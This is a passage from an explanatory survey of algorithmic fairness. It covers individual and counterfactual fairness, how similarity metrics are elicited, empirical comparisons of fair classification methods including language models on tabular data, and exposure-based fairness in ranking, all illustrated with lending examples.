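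D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and the metric is the difference between two people's chances. Applicants with chances of 49% and 51% are 0.02 apart, but the first is always refused and the second always approved, so their approval probabilities differ by 1, fifty times what the condition allows. If the lender instead approves each person with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, the approval probabilities also differ by 0.02, and the condition holds. To meet the condition without randomising, a lender must make the same decision for any two people whom the metric places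 less than 1 apart.

Randomising can be expensive, because this lender also approves one in ten of the people who have a 10% chance of repaying. If a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 1 and applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the sharp cut-off earns 0.25 per applicant. The best individually fair rule earns 0.167, two-thirds as much.

But suppose the metric counts each percentage point of difference ten times, up to the maximum distance of 1. The lender can then refuse everyone below 45%, approve everyone above 55%, and raise the approval probability steadily from 0% to 100% in between. The borrowers at 49% and 51% now have approval probabilities of 40% and 60%, and the lender keeps 99.7% of its profit. The cost of individual fairness therefore depends heavily on the scale of the metric. Dwork and colleagues show that, for any given metric, the standard method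 of linear programming efficiently finds the least costly fair rule.

The condition applies to people's chances before the lender tosses its coin, so two identical borrowers can still get different answers. Someone who loses the toss may feel no better treated than someone who just missed a cut-off. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, also cites the objection that the principle forbids sharp legal limits such as a minimum driving age.

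It does have one clear advantage over the group criteria, which is that two people are enough to prove a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of an individual criterion should produce finite evidence of this kind. The lender that chose carefully in group A and at random in group B satisfied demographic parity, but anyone could expose it by comparing two applicants with the same record. (Researchers have also adapted the principle to ranked lists, where similar items should get similar exposure.)

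### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Ideally, it would capture who is truly similar. Otherwise, they would accept society's best approximation, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. That approximation should be public and open to revision.

Lenders already use a metric of sorts, the credit score. But spouses can have very different credit scores, so under this metric the Apple Card couples would have had no complaint. A better metric may need information that the lender does not have, such as a record of repaid payday loans. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) makes the more general point that in many realistic settings, the right metric is not a simple function of the recorded features.

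Several researchers have tried to learn the metric by asking people. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of records each from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two people in each pair should get the same prediction. The students saw the defendants' features but not whether they had reoffended. They got no guidance on what fairness meant, so a student who thought police arrest minorities too readily could discount minority defendants' criminal histories. The researchers then trained models whose predictions could differ by no more than a set amount for any pair that a student had said should get the same prediction.

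This avoids constructing a full metric, but it covers only the pairs that someone has judged. To cover everybody, researchers have to generalise from those judgements, and the choice of method may matter less than one might expect. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements of reoffending risk and found that several methods predicted people's ratings about equally well, though they differed in how consistent they were with new comparisons.

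People find it easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third than to put a number on the similarity. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) combines many such comparisons with a few numerical judgments, but its method requires every comparison to be correct. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses only comparisons and allows for mistakes. It assumes that people answer more reliably when the difference between the two squared distances is larger. For example, if the squared distances from applicant i to applicants j and k are 1 and 2, an expert would correctly pick j as closer 73% of the time. The algorithm looks for the weights on applicants' features, and on combinations of features, that make the observed answers most likely.

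On five datasets, including one on credit card defaults, classifiers trained with the learned metric had fairness scores within 1% of those under the true metric. However, Olson and colleagues generated the true metric at random and simulated people's answers. For the synthetic datasets, they used several hundred thousand simulated answers about 120 people. Their result shows that the method works if real people's answers follow the assumed pattern, which is the most doubtful assumption.

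*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) is a much smaller study, with real respondents. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of COMPAS defendants from each community, Black and white, and said whether a risk tool should treat the two people similarly. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then judged 200 pairs each and said whether the gap between two similar defendants' scores was acceptable. It is sensible to ask about gaps separately because the scale of the metric matters so much. But each respondent in this second part saw only pairs from their own community, so it left out comparisons between Black and white defendants. Those are the comparisons that reveal racial discrimination, and Dwork and colleagues expected them to be the hardest to automate.

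### Four objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness and that developers should not rely on it alone. The simplest of the four objections is that a decision-maker can treat similar people alike and still treat them all badly. A university that rejects every applicant satisfies individual fairness, and so does a court that adds the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score. Fleisher doubts that such cases can be dismissed as unjust or harmful but not unfair, and notes that this distinction would make individual fairness less useful for anyone who wants ethical decisions.

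The second objection is that the human judges may share a prejudice. Learning methods usually assume that the judges' mistakes are random, so more answers give a better metric. But if most judges take a late payment more seriously when the borrower belongs to group B, more answers make the metric reproduce that prejudice more precisely. Fleisher recommends checking group criteria as well, since a bias that is invisible in any single comparison may show up in the totals.

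Fleisher's third objection is that someone has to decide what is fair before building the similarity metric. Two universities might both take race into account. One has learned to prefer white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 on the SAT counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. The universities disagree about who is similar, but each can produce a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so individual fairness cannot distinguish between them.

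This is a strong objection to individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but not to its use. A lender that has decided which differences matter still has to apply that decision consistently to thousands of people, and the condition can be used to check whether it has. Fleisher accepts that individual fairness can be used this way.

The last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between two applicants with the same grades and test scores, Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose, which seems reasonable. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then Bridget is as far away as Claire both before and after the retake. Claire's distance therefore cannot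 have changed, but her higher score brought her closer to the ideal.

The committee could answer that being undecided only means the distances are too close to each other to act on. The objection is also weaker in lending than in admissions, because the chance of repayment provides a common scale.

### The conflict with demographic parity

An individually fair lender can still select two groups at very different rates. For example, a lender might use the three-value score from the section on calibration and measure how different two people are by the difference between their scores. In group A, 40 of the 100 applicants score 90%, 30 score 70% and 30 score 10%. In group B, 10 of the 100 score 90%, 20 score 70% and 70 score 10%.

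Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce is the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. In group B, 40 people would have to move from 10% to 70%, and 30 from 70% to 90%. The average distance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.30, so selection rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. A lender that approves each person with a probability equal to their score reaches this limit.

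Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition is closely related to a group criterion, under which the gap between groups' average scores can be no larger than the gap between their base rates.

Now suppose the lender must approve 50 people in each group, and does so by taking the highest scores first.

| Score | Chance of approval, group A | Chance of approval, group B |
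|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40/40 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| 70% | 10/30 = 33% | 20/20 = 100% |
| 10% | 0/30 = 0% | 20/70 = 29% |

Of two applicants with a score of 70%, the one in group B is certain to get a loan and the one in group A has a one-in-three chance. The metric puts them at distance zero, so the lender violates individual fairness by 67 percentage points. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same conflict with group-specific thresholds.

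To satisfy both conditions, a rule would have to give applicants with the same score the same chance of selection in both groups, and the groups' selection rates would have to match. The rates match only if the chance for applicants scoring 10% is a weighted average of the chances for those scoring 70% and 90%, with weights of one quarter and three quarters. The lender must then either give everyone the same chance, which makes the score useless, or prefer the lowest scorers to some applicants with higher scores.

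Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise they call fair affirmative action, which enforces parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. The method matches members of the smaller group to members of the larger one, minimizing the total distance between matched people, and treats each member of the smaller group like their match. The result resembles race-norming. An alternative is to change the metric, on the view that the original does not capture potential that people had no chance to develop.

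In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the real disagreement between individual and group fairness is about why the groups differ. Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. The bank might decide that this difference is unjust if it arose because clerks gave men more time to pay, or because more women were single parents with unpredictable costs. It could then equalize selection rates or adjust women's records before deciding who is similar to whom. If the bank thinks the difference comes from free choices, it could compare the raw records or require calibration.

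| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw records | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity of adjusted records | Demographic parity |

On this view, demographic parity conflicts with similarity of raw records because the two rest on opposite assumptions. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse raw record could have the same complaint under either criterion in the bottom row, so choosing an individual criterion does not protect him. Binns adds that no statistical model treats people as unique individuals, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same features.

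Binns is right that a lender should settle the moral question first, but the criteria in each row are not interchangeable. Adding 100 SAT points for everyone in a disadvantaged group helps a member who had expensive tuition as much as one who had none. It produces equal selection rates only if it closes the whole gap. Unlike exact parity, an adjusted metric can reflect a judgement that half the gap is unjust. The lender also needs some way to work out how much of the gap group membership causes.

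### Changing the person, not the record

Counterfactual fairness builds such causes into the criterion. It requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different, under a stated causal model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, express this as

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. X stands for the person's recorded features and U for unobserved background factors. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction the person would have received with the attribute set to a′ and the same background factors.

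Suppose the causes in a lending market are

group → savings ← prudence → repayment.

Prudence is unobserved. Each point of it adds $4,000 to a person's savings, and people in group A have $6,000 more because of gifts from their families. For now, suppose that only prudence affects repayment. To test a model on an applicant from group B with $8,000 in savings, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Savings of $8,000 in group B imply a prudence of 2.
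2. Change the attribute from B to A, and keep prudence at 2.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The applicant would have had $14,000, so the auditor runs the model on that figure.

A model that uses only savings fails, because it would give this person a better score with $14,000. It passes if it first subtracts $6,000 from the savings of everyone in group A, because it then scores this person on $8,000 in both cases.

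Flipping only the group field gives the opposite results. The savings stay at $8,000, so the model that ignores group passes. The other model fails because it subtracts $6,000 that the applicant never received. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that some researchers define the counterfactual this way, as the same record with the attribute flipped, so two audits described as tests of counterfactual fairness may give opposite results.

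Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance, in which people of one race prefer red cars, and so do aggressive drivers, but race has no effect on accidents. If an insurer charges more for red cars without taking race into account, its prices are unfair because race affects the choice of car. They prove that if the relationships are linear, ordinary regression on both race and car colour is counterfactually fair, because it removes this effect.

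### When the attribute affects a qualification

The criterion is more controversial if the attribute affects the outcome itself. Suppose savings also help people repay, because they cover emergencies. The chance of repayment is 40%, plus 10 percentage points for each point of prudence and 2 for each $1,000 of savings. A person with a prudence of 2 then has a 76% chance in group B and an 88% chance in group A.

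Counterfactual fairness requires the same score for both, perhaps 82%. That is too high for one and too low for the other, so the score is not calibrated within groups. Even a perfect predictor would violate counterfactual fairness if some people who default would have repaid had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues accept this, arguing that where people are penalized for an attribute outside their control, decisions should be based on the part of the outcome that the attribute did not cause, rather than on the true outcome.

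"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its definition on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year marks from entrance test scores and earlier grades. It assumed that race and sex had influenced the marks, scores and grades. One model predicted marks from an estimate of each student's unobserved "knowledge", and its errors were 6% larger than those of a model that used all the data. Another subtracted the part of each student's scores that race and sex predicted and used the remainder, and its errors were 5% larger. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the evaluation of fairness assumed that the paper's own causal model was true.

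Sometimes an attribute affects a decision through a route that seems legitimate. For example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men in graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, partly because they applied to more competitive courses. Suppose one course admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, whatever their sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easier course, and the rest apply to the other, the university admits 52 men and 28 women.

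Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the auditor treat some causal routes as acceptable. The auditor changes an applicant's sex but keeps their actual choice of course, and in this example the chance of admission stays the same. If the easier course admitted women at a lower rate than men, the test would detect it. Kusner and colleagues consider the route through course choice acceptable if the choice was the applicant's own. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from the easier courses would include that route in the test. Auditors make the same kind of judgement when they choose the legitimate factors in conditional demographic parity.

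### Can anyone check the causal model?

Data alone cannot establish what would have happened to a particular person in a different group. Suppose that half the applicants in each group have a good credit record and half have a bad one. In one causal model, everyone would have had the same record in the other group. In a second model, everyone would have had the opposite record. Both models fit the data perfectly, and would still do so if people could be assigned to groups at random. Yet a lender that approves everyone with a good record and rejects the rest is counterfactually fair under the first model and counterfactually unfair to every applicant under the second.

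Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, and recommend treating a causal model as provisional. They also cite a method for approximately satisfying the criterion under several competing models at once. This precaution is reasonable, but it covers only the models that someone thought to include. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) stresses that the criterion is defined relative to the true causal model, while a developer has only a fitted approximation. A lender can therefore claim counterfactual fairness only under its own assumptions, and should publish them.

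Requiring only that group membership has no effect on average can miss effects on individuals. The average effect of group on approval is zero in both models above, but in the second model half the applicants benefit from their group and half are harmed by it. Kusner and colleagues reject criteria based on average effects for this reason.

A deeper objection is that "the same person, but of another race" may not describe anything definite. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, examine a causal diagram like the Berkeley one, in which sex affects both the choice of department and admission. Such diagrams assume modularity, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bare physical trait with social effects. If the expectations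 that steer women towards certain departments are part of what being a woman means in that society, no one can change either the category or the expectations while holding the other fixed.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can measure the effect of perceived race by randomly assigning names to job applications and comparing employers' responses. This kind of experiment is well defined but narrower in scope. It can show whether a loan officer would have treated an applicant differently under another name, but not how much the applicant's family would have saved over two generations had its race been different.

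### Policies that nobody would choose

Even with a correct causal model, the criterion can lead to bad decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) argues that causal criteria typically produce strongly Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that some other feasible policy is better by every stakeholder's standards. In the paper's framework, stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters but otherwise want similar things. Efficient policies then set a threshold for each group and approve the candidates above it.

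An example shows how counterfactual fairness can prevent this. A public loan fund has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and can make 100 loans. In group A, 50 people have good records and a 90% repayment rate, and 50 have medium records and a 60% repayment rate. Everyone in group B has a medium record and a 60% repayment rate, but half of them would have had a good record if they had been in group A.

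Applicants in group A with good records and those with medium records would all have had medium records in group B, so they must have the same chance of a loan as group B applicants with medium records. The fund must therefore treat good and medium records in group A alike. If it gives every applicant a 50% chance, about 25 of its 50 loans in group A go to people with medium records. If it gave all 50 to people with good records instead, 7.5 more loans would be repaid on average, and group B would get as many loans as before. Both people who care only about repayment and people who also want group B to get its share would prefer this.

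Applicants in group A with medium records would not prefer it, because they would lose their chance of a loan. Someone who thinks nobody should benefit from a record they owe to their group would not prefer it either. The result counts against counterfactual fairness if the aim is good outcomes for the public, but it is less persuasive to those who value the criterion for its own sake.

### How close is it to demographic parity?

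In the first savings example, if prudence is distributed the same way in both groups, a lender that approves everyone with a prudence of at least 2 approves the same share of each group. In practice, the lender would set a savings threshold of $8,000 for group B and $14,000 for group A. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case. Kusner and colleagues prove that the implication holds whenever the recorded features and the attribute together determine the background factors exactly, and everything the model uses is independent of the attribute.

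If savings are a less precise measure of prudence in group B, the estimates for that group will bunch around the average, so a high threshold will select fewer of its members and parity will fail. In 2023, Rosenblatt and Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, whereas Anthis and Veitch found that it can coincide with demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, depending on how bias entered the data.

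Equal selection rates are enough for parity but not for counterfactual fairness. The lender that chose at random in group B would fail the counterfactual test, because a prudent applicant in group B would have been much more likely to get a loan had they belonged to group A.

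## How well the methods for fair classification work

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for making a classifier meet a fairness criterion, and have tested most of them on the same few tabular datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. Over 100 of these appeared only once, while 118 articles used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit.

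### The test tables

The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to its source and found that this cut-off distorts results. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that answered "no" for everyone would therefore be right about 88% of the time for Black people. An ordinary logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, so the poorer groups appear to get better predictions.

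The income cut-off also affects how well fairness methods seem to work. When Ding and colleagues moved it to around $25,000, close to the median income, equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000.

The other two tables have worse problems. German Credit has only 1,000 rows, from 1973 to 1975, and a coding mistake makes it impossible to recover people's sex reliably. Fabris and colleagues list many papers that used sex as the sensitive attribute anyway. COMPAS has the processing error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* describes, and it relies on arrests, which may not measure crime well. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts most of the objections to COMPAS but uses it so that readers can compare the results with earlier ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives a similar reason for using all three tables. The reason is understandable,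 but this practice keeps bad tables in use.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement called folktables from a larger census survey that Americans must answer by law. Its five tasks include predicting income, employment and public health insurance coverage. Each task has data for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, and the national income table for 2018 has 1.66 million rows. The effect of a fairness method varied greatly between states, and a model trained on one state's data could become more or less fair when applied to another. More data did not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Folktables is still easier than real lending because no outcomes are missing.

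### Unprocessing

Early comparisons of the methods gave unstable rankings. Friedler and colleagues (2019), cited in Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), found that results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two further problems in the many papers that claimed to improve on post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize error rates. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize the rates exactly but allowed their own method a small gap, which reduces accuracy less than exact equality does. They also often started from different underlying models, so a new method could score higher just because its model predicted better.

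Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, and a model trained with a fairness method is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both counts, but unprocessing makes them comparable by keeping the second model's scores and giving each group the threshold that produces the most accurate decisions, regardless of the gap. If the second model then reaches only 81%, its scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's, and the developer would do better to post-process the ordinary model to a 5-point gap. If it reaches 83%, the fairness method has produced better scores, and the developer should post-process those.

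Unprocessing hardly changes ordinary models. Their scores are usually close to calibrated within groups, so the same threshold is best for everyone.

Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods that act before or during training. Some combinations don't work, which left 20 pairings, including the four models with no fairness method. They trained 50 versions of each with different settings, or 1,000 models per test. They ran 11 tests: the five folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with two, and a medical survey of about 49,000 people. For each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, then picked the most accurate one on validation data and post-processed it to every size of gap between groups.

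That single model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, in all 11 tests, within the margin of error. The best model always used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. But in three of the five tasks with four racial groups, the winning scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods predict better because they use far more computing time, sometimes 10 to 100 times as much. Fairness methods may therefore still be useful, but the result shows that a developer should look for the best scores first and set the thresholds afterwards.

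Theory had given some reason to expect this. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that post-processing is nearly optimal if the score is close to the best possible one. Gradient boosting's scores probably are that close on large tables. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing is not optimal, but none of the 11,000 models was such a case. Allowing a small gap also helps in practice. In one example, allowing a 5-point gap removed the need to make random decisions for some people, which exact equality had required.

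The study covers only equalized odds and tabular data, and it leaves out the many published methods with no usable code. A bigger problem for some users is that group-specific thresholds require the sensitive attribute when a decision is made. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to consider it then. A method that needs the attribute only during training could be their best option, even if it performs worse in this study.

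### Who gains and who loses

A fairness method can narrow a gap between groups by helping the group that was doing worse, harming the other group, or both. Earlier studies of image and text classifiers often found levelling down, where a method makes predictions worse for one or more groups and better for none. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) checked eight methods for levelling down on tabular data. They used 44 tasks from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and repeated each run 20 times.

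Thirty-two of the tasks had one sensitive attribute, which gives 256 combinations of method and task. The table below gives the number of statistically significant changes. "Favoured" means the group that the original data favour, such as men in the Adult dataset.

| | Favoured group: rose, fell | Other group: rose, fell |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 19, 133 | 164, 8 |
| True positive rate | 19, 130 | 142, 11 |
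| False positive rate | 17, 117 | 156, 7 |

Levelling down was therefore uncommon. The gains and losses did not cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. A method that rebalances the training data lowered the favoured group's true positive rate by 3.5 percentage points on average and raised the other group's by 8.1. Equalized odds post-processing lowered the favoured group's rate by 4.3 points and raised the other group's by 2.5.

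What counts as a gain is also debatable. Chen and colleagues treat a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because a false positive gives someone the favourable decision. That makes sense for a job interview, but much less for a loan that the borrower will fail to repay. Another problem is that four of the 32 tasks compare men with women in the German Credit dataset, which does not reliably record sex.

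Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method only to the less favoured group. The favoured group kept its outcomes, accuracy was about the same, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender that can make a few more loans could use this approach, but a university with a fixed number of places could not. The approach also means openly using different procedures for different groups.

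### When thresholds backfire

Post-processing looks much less reliable in Narla's evaluation, which applied the threshold tool from Fairlearn, a popular software package, to eight domains including bail, lending, healthcare and education, two of which used the same law school data. When Narla used the tool to equalize selection rates, the gap between the most and least selected groups narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points. The gap fell from 35 points to 3 for one model in the law school data, but grew from 55 points to 71 for one COMPAS model.

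Most of these failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a group of one can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the same COMPAS model's gap fell from 39 points to 19, and the number of successes rose to 13 out of 14.

The remaining failure occurred because the tool had chosen its thresholds on the data used to train the model, a random forest that had practically memorised its training examples. The model's scores on those examples were unrealistically good, so the thresholds did not suit new people, and the gap grew from 24 points to 36. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to less than 1 point. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data and only the largest racial groups, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results.

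Narla also warns that the tool can do harm where there is little to correct, but the evidence for this is weak. In three of the four cases where the gap started below 5 points, the tool widened it, by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. The two larger increases come from farm loans, where the "groups" are types of business.

In a more worrying case, a consumer lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, but only by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in all four groups, when 20% actually defaulted. Part of this overprediction was unrelated to fairness, because the tool also maximised a different measure of accuracy from the original model. Narla acknowledges that the study needed a comparison with an unconstrained model that maximised the same measure as the tool, which is the kind of baseline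 that unprocessing provides.

### Language models on tables

Some developers now give tabular data to a large language model, a system trained mainly to predict text. They turn each row into a sentence listing its fields and values, put a few labelled examples in the prompt and ask for a prediction. To make the predictions fairer, they choose the examples carefully, for instance by taking half from each group.

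*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods that prompt a language model with eight conventional ones on Adult, COMPAS and a table of credit card customers. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, with 16 examples per prompt. The conventional methods were both fairer and more accurate. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, their accuracy averaged 83.4%, compared with 78.5% for the language model methods. Across six tasks, their gaps in true positive rates between groups were 60% smaller.

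Nearly three-quarters of that difference comes from a single task, COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute. When GPT-4o-mini was given no examples, its true positive rates on this task differed between racial groups by 78 percentage points, compared with 24 for ordinary classifiers. With this task excluded, the conventional methods' gaps were still about 35% smaller.

When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three other newer language models on the Adult dataset, the conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

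Earlier papers reported better results for language models, partly because they used balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of each outcome. Balancing gives both groups the same base rate, so a model with equal error rates also has equal selection rates. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to natural test data on Adult, the average gap in selection rates between men and women rose from 7 points to 16, while the gap in true positive rates barely changed, from 9.3 points to 8.9.

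Language models did better after fine-tuning (further training) on the whole table instead of 16 examples. Two small models then reached 87.1% accuracy on Adult, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary classifiers. But none of the 18 fairness comparisons showed a significant advantage over conventional methods. The comparison also left out gradient boosting, the strongest model in Cruz and Hardt's tests, so it may favor the language models.

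### Building fairness into a pretrained model

A tabular foundation model also makes predictions from labelled examples without retraining, but its developers train it on tables instead of text, and the best ones are very accurate. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained one called FairTFM to be fair as well, using 300,000 synthetic tables. They treated a randomly chosen field in each table as the sensitive attribute. One part of the model predicted the outcome and another predicted the sensitive attribute. Training penalised the model for retaining information that made the sensitive attribute easier to predict, with a setting to control the size of the penalty.

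They tested it on 120 tasks, one for each combination of the five folktables problems, eight states and three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race). The averages were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, an ordinary foundation model | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 14.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 14.4 points |
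| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 13.4 points |
| FairTFM, light penalty | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, heavy penalty | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |

According to Ding and colleagues' national figures, always giving the more common answer is right about 64% of the time on average across these five problems and produces no gaps. With the heavy penalty, FairTFM is less than 5 points more accurate than that, so its small gaps may partly reflect how little it predicts. Its results with the light penalty are more impressive, because it is as accurate as logistic regression and clearly fairer.

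The main comparisons do not include TabPFNv2.5 with group-specific thresholds. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that this would be the strongest competitor, since it starts with much more accurate scores. However, FairTFM has the practical advantage of needing the sensitive attribute only for the labelled examples, not for the person being assessed. In a smaller test on income in Alabama, FairTFM was competitive with conventional models trained under fairness constraints, but those models did better on equalized odds when the sensitive attribute was age.

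### Different measures, different winners

These studies all find that developers can often narrow the gaps on tabular data substantially, and that the quality of the underlying scores matters a great deal. Their findings differ on which method is best, but much of the difference comes from how they measure success.

Li and colleagues' results for COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt. Equalized odds post-processing was 60.9% accurate with an average gap in error rates of 2.8 points, while a method that adjusts the training data was 65.1% accurate with a gap of 5.1 points. Most developers would prefer the second. But this version of post-processing changes the final yes-or-no predictions rather than thresholds on a score, and it aims for exactly equal error rates. Finding out which approach is better would require post-processing the scores to a gap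 of 5.1 points and comparing the accuracy.

Even the measures of equalized odds differ. Suppose one group's true positive rate is 10 points higher than the other's, and its false positive rate is 10 points lower. Cruz and Hardt take the larger of the two gaps, which is 10. Li and colleagues average the sizes of the gaps and also get 10. Chen and colleagues average the signed gaps, which cancel, so the model scores a perfect 0 even though its false negative and false positive rates are both higher for one group.

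The measured gap also depends on how many groups are compared. On the folktables income task, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but 16 points when Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and white people. On two of the other tasks, the two-group gap was below 1 point before anyone tried to reduce it, so almost any method would have looked successful.

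## Fairness in ranking

*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) points out that a classifier labels each case independently, while a ranking places candidates relative to each other. A lender can approve every applicant above its threshold, but only one candidate can be ranked first, and moving anyone up moves someone else down. Even two equally good candidates must take different positions.

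People look mostly at the top of a list, a habit known as position bias. An item's exposure is the attention it is likely to get because of its position. Researchers often estimate it as 1/log₂(1 + rank).

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Singh and Joachims give the example of six people looking for a software job. Each has a relevance score, the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If a website sorts them by relevance, the men take the top three places. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 (4%) lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower, at 0.39 compared with 0.71.

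Some fairness criteria for rankings restrict who appears near the top, and others share out exposure.

### Who appears near the top

The simplest criterion compares each group's share of the top results, such as the top 10, with its share of all candidates. But a recruiter may stop reading after three names or thirty. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports that on XING, a German job site, women made up 27% of the top 40 results for "economist" but only 10% of the top 10. It therefore proposes testing every prefix of the list, meaning the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on.

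The user of FA\*IR sets a target share for a protected group, such as women. Zehlike and colleagues compare the ranking with a fair process that fills each place at random, choosing a protected candidate with probability equal to the target share. A ranking fails if, among the top places, however many are counted, the probability of this process producing that few protected candidates or fewer is no higher than a chosen significance level.

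Suppose the target proportion of protected candidates is one half and the significance level is 0.1. If a fair coin flip decided whether each place went to a protected candidate, the chance of having none would be 12.5% in the top 3 and 6.25% in the top 4. Only the second is below 10%, so the top 3 may include none, but the top 4 must include at least one. The chance of at most one is 10.9% in the top 6 and 6.25% in the top 7, so the top 7 must include at least two.

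The algorithm builds a ranking by sorting protected and other candidates into separate queues. It takes the best remaining candidate from either queue, unless it needs a protected candidate to meet the minimum.

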